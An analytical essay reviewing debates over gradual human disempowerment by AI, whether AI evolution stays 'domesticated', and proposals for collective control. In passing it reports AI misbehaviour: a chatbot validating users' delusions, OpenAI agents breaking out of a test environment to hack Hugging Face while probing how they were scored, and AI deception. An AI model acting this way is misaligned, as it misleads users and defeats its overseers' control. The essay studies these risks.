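Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, customs and works of art that compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed people to remember and repeat it, which limited how much it could harm those people. The Shakers, for example, were a Christian sect that forbade sex and so had to rely on converts. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

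If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who believe it, and it need not die out with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company.

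Sydney did little damage, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. It also spread largely because people found it interesting, so it's a poor example of an idea that doesn't need people to spread. Their worry about speed is more convincing. Societies took many years to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and AI systems may produce new kinds of persuasion faster than people can learn to recognise them.

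AI companions could gently weaken people's influence over each other. A lonely man who talks to one every evening may well be happier, because it's patient and always available. But he'll get more of his opinions from the companion and fewer from his neighbours.

### How one loss leads to another

The economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check, but they can also influence one another in harmful ways. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Tobacco companies, however, used their money for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the same reason to lobby and advertise, and more money to do it with as they replaced more workers.

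Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to rescue another may only move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend more on the state. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state would help, but it would also give more power to anyone who can manipulate the voters.

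Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing wages and what wage-earners buy, and 20 per cent by taxing company profits. A general strike that halved the taxes collected from workers would cut the government's revenue by 40 per cent, so ministers would want to settle quickly.

AI systems then take over most office work, and later most driving and factory work. Wages fall, profits rise sharply, and voters elect a party that promises to tax the profits and pay everyone a monthly allowance. The allowance leaves most people better off than when they had jobs. The government now gets 90 per cent of its revenue from five AI companies and 10 per cent from everyone else. If everyone else halved their payments in protest, the government would lose only 5 per cent of its revenue.

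The government's interests have changed, although the ministers may be the same decent people. A power station for data centres brings in revenue, while a university mostly costs money. If the five companies are equally large, the government could lose nearly a fifth of its revenue if one moved abroad, so ministers listen carefully when one complains about a law. Ministers also buy drones to replace most of the police, which saves money and reduces crime.

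A few years later the government freezes the allowance while prices rise. People protest, but they have no jobs to strike from and hardly any taxes to withhold, and the drones sent to control them won't refuse orders out of sympathy, as soldiers with relatives in the crowd might. People can still vote, but they get most of their news from assistants run by the same five companies, and any party that wants to pay the allowance has to keep those companies happy. Eventually, although no AI system has ever disobeyed an order, a prime minister can postpone an election because nobody whose cooperation he needs objects.

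The closest real examples are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can be less responsive to their citizens because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, extends the comparison to states that live on taxes on AI profits, and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run, so Saudi Arabia illustrates the argument better than a poor country would.

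Norway is a partial counterexample. It has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so good institutions can survive a great deal of unearned money. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and its state still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Whether good institutions can survive when the state needs nothing from its people is unknown, because no country has been in that position.

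The loss would also have to be permanent to count as the kind of catastrophe Kulveit's group fears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on machines doesn't prove either. In the example above, voters could probably have reversed course when the allowance began, but it would have been much harder once the drones had replaced the police.

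### The difference from a takeover

Gradual disempowerment requires neither an AI system with hidden goals nor a sudden jump in ability, because companies, officials and ordinary users hand work over to AI for sensible reasons of their own. In the more familiar story of AI catastrophe, a system develops its own goals, hides them until it is strong enough, and then seizes control in days or weeks. Building systems without such goals would prevent that, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, aligning each machine with its owner would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. One AI system might cut a company's wage bill, another lobby for lower taxes and a third write the advertisements. Each could do exactly what its owner wants, and together they would still leave people with less influence, even if no owner wanted that.

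This argument may underrate what obedient machines could do for people. Citizens with loyal, highly capable AI advisers could ask them how to avoid gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But good advice doesn't remove the incentives to replace people. A company's adviser might explain the danger perfectly and still have to report that keeping human staff would put the company out of business.

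*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts stories of human extinction by who, if anyone, intended the killing. In the story where nobody intended it, robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops, so landowners cover the farmland with them, and most people starve. This depends on governments giving robots legal rights and votes, which Kulveit's argument doesn't need. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility to avoid, and it gives no reason to expect that outcome.

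### The missing resistance

Readers of these scenarios may wonder what everybody else is doing. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, developed this question into a detailed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. They leave out opposing feedback, which counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room.

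Jedlička thinks the argument leaves out conflict, among other things. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance like this, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who know how to organise. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost theirs.

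He also thinks the scenarios neglect interpretation, meaning that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast that machines will soon make people powerless could have the opposite effect, by leading people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a disruption in which the expected arrival of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI. The beliefs need not be accurate. People who blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused will be just as angry as if AI had caused them.

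Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because the European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both companies and public debate.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a formal model in which governments keep attending to visible crises, move their analysts to emergencies and gradually lose the ability to govern without AI. In the simulations, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years away if governments adopt safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, and would be different if an angry public changed the rules after ten years.

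In the summary of their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice their influence fading and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop unrest before it spread. Countries that held back on AI would also become weaker than those that didn't, so the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence.

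They could add that resistance works mainly while people still have something to withhold. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, gives this reply some support. It argues that governments respond slowly to changes in work, and that institutions may suffer deep damage before job losses show up in tax receipts or political anger.

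Jedlička is surely right that the process would not be smooth, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says too little about the people who would fight it. But he doesn't show that they would win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers of 1811 had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also allows that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The outcome would then depend on whether people resisted before they lost the means to do so.

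### Evidence from work and pay

If machines are replacing human labour, workers' share of income should fall, and in the United States it is at a record low. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) cites preliminary official data that put labour's share of output in that quarter at 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 per cent for the same quarter of 2025, then a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises the data behind these figures, so small differences between releases may not mean much. Workers' share of national income, a different measure, is lower still, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it was less than half.

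AI can't explain most of this fall. According to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, labour's share was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, and much of the drop came in the 2000s, long before companies had chatbots. The fall has also been slow, at 12 points in about 75 years. At that pace the share would take more than 300 years to reach zero, so the argument depends on the fall becoming much faster.

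Other figures from late 2026 are mixed. The Tribune reports that output in the third quarter grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours worked grew at only 0.1 per cent, as one would expect if machines were doing more of the work. But productivity varies from quarter to quarter for many reasons. Layoffs in September were little changed at 1.6 million, and the number of people who quit their jobs rose to 3.4 million. Workers usually quit less when they expect to be replaced.

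Labour's share of income is a crude test of human influence, because a company could keep all its staff and still let an AI system make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose two better measures of who is in charge: how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, according to a figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that individual use of AI was already weakening people's control over their own lives. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which would presumably prefer that the study find few such signs. Finding many would support the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which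 the other two helped write.

In this study a person is disempowered to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is weak evidence of agreement.

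Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI system might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that they really were prophets or the targets of a conspiracy. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018 per cent, users had done something that went against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers may be higher, since users who regret taking Claude's advice don't always come back to say so.

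About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and that the assisted work may then express human values less faithfully. Their results give this limited support, because potential for harm was rarest in the kind of conversation most closely tied to paid work.

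The study also covered conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially after May 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. Users gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Because developers use human feedback to train their models, they could make assistants more disempowering by giving users what they like.

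## The case that people will go on choosing which machines are copied

Boudry and Friederich accept most of Hendrycks's premises but reject his conclusion. They agree that AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier systems and compete, so selection does act on them. But they think people direct that selection by deciding which AI systems get copied, much as breeders decided which spaniels had puppies.

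In a popular summary of his paper with Friederich, Boudry writes that Friederich worries much more about AI than he does, and that the two philosophers had spent years trying to persuade each other. By the end, Friederich was less afraid of evolution in particular, though still afraid of AI for other reasons, and Boudry was taking evolution more seriously.

### Control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich use a common test of domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Owners usually put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it, so over many generations most breeds have become friendly. House cats only partly pass, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds on its own has gone feral. Selection is then blind, meaning that no person chooses which animals breed.

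By this test, today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly altered copies of itself that competed with one another. When a chatbot urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company hurries to change it, much as a breeder would stop breeding a dog that snaps at children.

Boudry and Friederich therefore think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems are under selection, but relies on animals that nobody bred to show that these systems will become selfish. Hendrycks does mention the difference between natural and artificial selection, but he sets it aside in an appendix because it has little importance for biological theory. The difference still matters a good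 deal for predicting whether AI systems will be dangerous.

This is a good objection to the claim that selection by itself makes machines selfish, but it doesn't show that the breeders will choose well. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders also produced the American Bully XL, a dog that can be dangerous even to its owner. An army that bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible would also have domesticated them, in this sense.

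Some biologists reject the test. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, note that between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. They also doubt that domestication usually began with a deliberate choice. Rice farming attracted the wild ancestors of chickens, and more than 500 years passed before people began eating chickens regularly. Lord and colleagues would call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside surroundings that people create. That definition includes house sparrows, although nobody decided which sparrows should breed.

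On that definition every AI system is domestic, even a program that copies itself from server to server against everyone's wishes, because it still needs the servers. Boudry and Friederich could drop the word and keep their claim that control over copying is what matters. Dogs still complicate that claim, because nobody breeds most of the dogs alive today. They are also partly reassuring, since most get along with people well enough to live off people's rubbish. Free-living pigs are less reassuring, because they do about $800 million of damage a year in the United States alone and thrive despite intensive culling.

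### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how accurately traits pass from parent to offspring. Copying has to be accurate enough to preserve improvements but imperfect enough to let new traits appear. Another is whether small changes in an organism make small differences to its success, which lets a population improve gradually. A third is whether success depends on the organism's own features or on luck.

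Wild animals score highly on all three. Other populations are marginal cases. Successful empires, for example, grow at the expense of weaker ones but don't reproduce.

The dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is how far intelligent agents direct the process, an idea they take partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Agents can direct variation by designing the changes, or direct selection by deciding which variants to copy. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has the larger effect. A farmer who waits for random mutations but breeds only from the calmest cows will still end up with calm cows.

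| Population | Where variation comes from | What decides which are copied | Status by the control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Breeders | Domesticated |
| House cats | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly the cats' own choice of mates | Partly domesticated |
| Most computer viruses | Little or nothing, once the author releases them | The program copies itself wherever it can | Outside control, but hardly evolving |
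| Current AI models | Mostly changes that engineers design | Developers, customers and regulators | Domesticated |

AI models are marginal cases of Darwinian evolution in other ways too. Developers borrow methods from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, so a model doesn't descend from a single line, and it may include a large change that somebody designed from scratch. Boudry and Friederich infer that natural selection has less influence on such a population. They may be right, but the framework measures how Darwinian a process is, not how dangerous it is. Müller's group lists both the borrowing and the designed changes among its reasons for thinking that AI could change alarmingly fast.

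The difference will matter if machines start designing their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that a self-improving AI system would plan its own development, so selection would be no blinder than it is under human breeders. They expect blind selection to keep declining as intelligence increases, because clever machines wouldn't leave their future to such a clumsy process. But they also write that such systems would be "very much in control of their own evolution", which is what Hoshor predicted. Their argument makes blind selection a less likely route to that outcome but leaves other routes open.

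Foresight also helps little when it serves the wrong aim. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent judges its own improvements by a mistaken standard. The harder the agent searches, the sooner it reaches the wrong behaviour.

### Whether competition spoils the breeding

Hendrycks worries most that competition will force careful breeders to become careless. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting the accidents, although critics once predicted that competing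 operators would cut corners.

Boudry applies the same reasoning to rival states. A government may well want a robot that kills its enemies, but not one that might turn against its own generals.

These examples are encouraging, but they are easy cases for the argument. Airline customers have a strong reason to care about crashes because they are on the plane, and crashes are hard to hide. If a company's AI agent cheats suppliers, the company's customers might never find out, or might like the lower prices. Boudry himself says that nuclear power became safe largely because a frightened public demanded strict regulation, so that example supports regulating AI more than trusting the market.

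Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, but a general AI system has so many uses that nobody could list all the ways it might do harm. Engineers also don't understand in detail how AI systems work inside. To this second point, they reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They mention that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. But a poisonous potato makes only some people ill before farmers stop planting it, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI failures are as small and as easy to notice.

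*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a market can select for a trait that nobody asked for. The researchers set up populations of 20 AI agents to do hard arithmetic, such as multiplying five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers gave its replacement an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

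In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, agents paid no fine but were charged one unit for each token, a small chunk of text that a language model produces. The average agent used 309 tokens at first, so it lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less lasted longer. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 per cent, because an agent that skips its working usually gets the sum wrong.

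The agents couldn't have been scheming, since nobody told them the rules or whether their answers were right. Random changes to the instructions don't explain the fall in accuracy either. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the rise was not statistically significant.

Both sides can use this result. As Boudry and Friederich would expect, the breeder's rule decided which trait spread, and a rule that punished mistakes produced accurate agents. But the second market rewarded, and got, agents that no one would want for a calculating service. Real customers would soon notice that nine sums in ten were wrong. They might take much longer to notice that a cheap AI lawyer was writing bad contracts.

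### Boudry's letter and the comparison with malware

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter by Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*. It condensed an essay of his, a version of which had appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry agreed with Müller's group that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but he thought they overstated how close it was.

Part of this disagreement is factual. Müller's group sees the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open ecosystems. In this system, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions become parents of the next. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of programming problems used to measure success, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has offspring. He is right that this is still a breeding programme, even though the agents make the changes to their own code.

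Boudry also denies that cleverer systems must be harder to control. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and the best ones now beat every grandmaster without showing any sign of rebellion. But chess computers are weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only move chess pieces, while an agent that writes code, sends emails and spends money has many more ways to cause trouble.

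Boudry thinks that self-copying AI systems will probably get loose at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects the result to resemble the contest between computer viruses and security companies. A new virus may spread quickly because nobody recognises it, and some viruses rewrite parts of their own code to stay hidden, but security companies soon learn to detect them. No virus has taken over the internet in the decades this has gone on. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

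The record is evidence that defenders can keep up with human attackers. It is weaker evidence that they could keep up with evolving programs, because most computer viruses don't vary, which is why Boudry and Friederich's paper treats them as a marginal case. Some viruses are designed to change their disguise, but they don't accumulate better ways of spreading, as an evolving population of programs would. Nobody has yet had to fight such a population on the open internet.

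A better reason to expect defenders to do well is that a large AI model needs expensive computers, whose owners will eventually question a higher electricity bill. This protection weakens as capable models become cheaper to run.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, since our ancestors helped to wipe out many large animals towards the end of the last ice age. But he argues that those animals were big and stupid, while feral AI systems would have to compete with AI systems on our side. This assumes that the systems on our side would stay on our side. People could also suffer a great deal without dying out. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease we have eradicated, so even a successful defence might mean living with feral AI permanently, as cities live with rats.

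### The reply, and what is really in dispute

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues treated deception by AI systems as a danger whether it came from evolution or from training. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they can produce a lie as easily as a love letter, and neither serves an interest of their own. A moth with false eyes on its wings survives to breed by fooling a bird, but according to Boudry, whether a language model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

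That last claim conflicts with his earlier essay, in which he says that AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If so, a model's chance of being copied depends partly on whether testers catch it deceiving. The rest of the exchange is largely about the meaning of a word, and a false statement can cost someone his savings whether or not the program had an interest in making it.

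Readers of Boudry's second essay raised a more awkward case. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One reader described this as self-preservation and replication in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. So the attack was not an example of evolution, and people had chosen to create every model involved. But it shows that people can control which models exist without controlling what those models do.

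Both sides accept that people testing AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, but they disagree about how much this matters. Boudry says that dog breeders managed well enough that way. Müller's group has the stronger case here, because millions of copies of a flawed AI model may be running before anyone finds the flaw, whereas a single dog with a hidden bad temper can do only limited harm.

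The question of self-copying is easier to settle, because Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce the cases they cite. Boudry can therefore be right that AI evolution is still domesticated, even if they are right that one of the barriers to its becoming feral has weakened.

Müller's group also compared AI with COVID-19, asking whether it was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a line of viruses that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has never evolved in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them. They meant that people knew how such diseases could emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He is probably right, but this hardly helps his side. He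 admits that if experts can't foresee how a virus will reach people, they may not foresee how AI will go feral either.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to base decisions on the worst possible outcomes. This would put the burden of proof on Boudry, who would have to show that the danger is remote. Boudry replies that precaution can also kill people. He says that Denmark, Britain and other countries restricted AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which would apply only to truly catastrophic and irreversible risks.

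Taken literally, the rule that Müller and colleagues propose would justify almost any restriction, because some expert can usually imagine a catastrophe. Boudry's examples could justify too little caution, because the vaccine's dangers were limited and doctors could measure them, and neither is true of the dangers of AI. It makes more sense to weigh each precaution by how much useful work it would prevent. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would prevent very little, since few people have a legitimate use for a program that nobody can recall. The "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes could also stop companies from publishing their models' weights. Many researchers and small firms depend on published weights, so that degree of control needs a stronger justification.

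Boudry supports the ban. Both sides agree that programs that copied themselves, varied and competed without supervision would be dangerous and very hard to stamp out. They disagree about how soon such programs might appear and whether defenders could contain them.

Better measurements could settle part of the question of timing. Rana and Singh suggest checking five things:

- whether a system can start new copies of itself
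- whether changes persist in later versions
- whether it can produce new variants
- whether anything rewards some variants over others
- whether it has access to tools such as web browsers and rented computers

A chatbot on a company's own servers might meet several of these conditions and still be unable to copy itself. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from renting computers or deploying themselves without human approval. A regulator could check whether such rules were followed without deciding whose intuition to trust.

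### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without arguing from evolution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and through institutions that people ran. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

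They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but the survey still illustrates their point that a technology can reach people much faster than it changes how they work.

They also doubt that intelligence alone brings power. A machine can do only what its surroundings allow, and people can limit its access, check its work and keep the authority to stop it. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, just as many people who once lifted things by hand now operate cranes. Companies that fail to supervise AI may suffer for it. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi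 business the following year.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was spreading faster than this account allowed, partly because professionals were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A nurse can ask a chatbot about a patient on her own, whereas she could not install an electric motor in the hospital.

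In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of these critics to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if it could do everything people can, and that today's AI should not run critical systems on its own. They still disagreed, mainly about whether AI that capable would arrive soon.

Slow adoption gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes than a sudden takeover would. It helps less against the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A hospital, for example, might hand its decisions over to machines over thirty years, with a sensible committee approving every step.

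## The case that people can keep control by acting together

A slow handover to machines, with a committee approving every step, would still put civilization on a new path. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, proposed studying the whole of that path, from now until civilization ends, and they call it a trajectory. They describe four types:

- **Status quo:** civilization stays much as it is now into the distant future.
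- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do civilization serious harm.
- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical:** civilization expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of space.

Machines that ran their own evolution would fit best under technological transformation. They would also be a catastrophe if they seriously harmed people, and they might begin an astronomical trajectory if they settled other planets and still counted as part of human civilization. A world in which people kept firm control of very capable machines would be a technological transformation too, so the category includes futures with either people or machines in charge.

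Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes. The Sun, for example, is gradually growing brighter and will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. This means people can't avoid the question for ever by keeping everything as it is, though it is no reason to expect an upheaval by 2100. Baum and colleagues also think some actions taken now may affect the long-term trajectory.

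### Why banning dangerous types would fail

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued that if competition would otherwise remove everything people value, they could prevent that loss only by acting together. He considered two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. People could stop more ruthless competitors from arising, or change the conditions of competition so that the ruthless ones no longer win.

Stopping accidental mutations would be fairly easy. An upload could check each copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt a machine's design so that almost any random change would ruin it. But new types can arise without copying errors. An upload might combine two rented modules that affect each other in unexpected ways, or pick up a new idea that changes what it wants. To prevent all of this, a society would have to forbid its members to experiment, improve themselves or reorganise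 anything. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

He doesn't think bans alone are enough, but he would still ban a few types, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, where the harm is clear and a ban has few drawbacks.

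### Changing what competition rewards

Fitness depends on an organism's surroundings, and for people and companies those surroundings include the law. A factory that dumps its waste in the river will beat its rivals if dumping is free, but heavy fines will make it lose to them. Society already helps to decide who is fit in this way, so Bostrom rejects the complaint that protecting eudaemonic agents would mean helping the unfit.

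A government could ban minds from outsourcing their thinking. That would reduce productivity, because outsourced modules would do many jobs better. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain whole. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the largest gains, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. It wouldn't need to protect them from every mindless competitor. People benefit from yeast and sheep without feeling threatened by them, and a population of unconscious robots might produce enough wealth to leave conscious beings better off.

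Besides his doubts about property rights, Bostrom gives two reasons why people who value conscious minds couldn't just pay for them in a free market. First, people's values may change over the generations, so that the descendants of music lovers stop caring about music. The second reason is the free-rider problem, in which everyone wants something but leaves others to pay for it. A million people might all want there to be happy, conscious beings in ten thousand years, but if each sees that one donation will make no difference and spends the money on a holiday instead, no money is raised.

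### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would work

A single country could adopt these taxes, but its economy would then grow more slowly than that of a country without them. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and in each, people run half of the activity and machines run the other half. As in the earlier example, machine-run activity grows at 10 per cent a year and human-run activity at 3 per cent, both compounded continuously. Each year the first country moves resources worth 3.5 per cent of machine-run activity to the human side, while the second country moves nothing. In the first country, the two halves therefore stay equal and both grow at 6.5 per cent.

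After 50 years, the second country's economy is about three times as large as the first's. After 100 years it is about 17 times as large, and machines run nearly all of it. The first country has controlled selection among its own machines but has started to lose a competition between countries. Bostrom expects it would eventually become marginal, disappear or drop the policy.

Having a smaller economy doesn't always mean losing control, however. New Zealand's economy is less than a hundredth the size of the American one, but New Zealanders still run their own country. A rival whose machines kept needing more land and electricity might be less willing to leave a small neighbour alone, but that is a prediction about future wars, which growth rates can't establish.

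Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently, because it would have no outside rivals that could overtake it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world government wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

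The most obvious forms of singleton are a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a stable alliance of leading powers. A superintelligent machine could also be one, and might do so little that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Even a moral code could be one, if its followers had to favour each other over everyone else. Once enough people followed it, the rest would have to join or miss out, like a trader in a town where all the other merchants deal only with members of their guild.

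The broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept, but also less informative. If any arrangement that reliably stops everyone from cheating counts as a singleton, it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can stop everyone from cheating. The practical question is how much power the arrangement would need. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, independent countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. The agreement worked without a world government. But manufacturers soon had substitutes for the chemicals, and nobody expected to gain world dominance by continuing to use them.

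Bostrom also suggests that if nobody created a singleton in advance, eudaemonic agents and their competitors might fight over resources, probably in alliances that included both. If technology let minds prove that they would stay loyal permanently, some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place in the winning alliance and be safe afterwards. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, which the world could have negotiated without a war.

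Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have moved from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. The trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also warns that people in a bad singleton would have no better-run country to flee to or copy. His 2004 paper treats whether anyone should try to build a singleton now as a separate question.

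### Slower and narrower kinds of control

Some proposals require less than permanent control of evolution. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level, then take a long time to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Many slave owners thought they were behaving decently, and people today may be making equally serious moral mistakes. It would be bad to build those mistakes into machines that then ran the world for ever.

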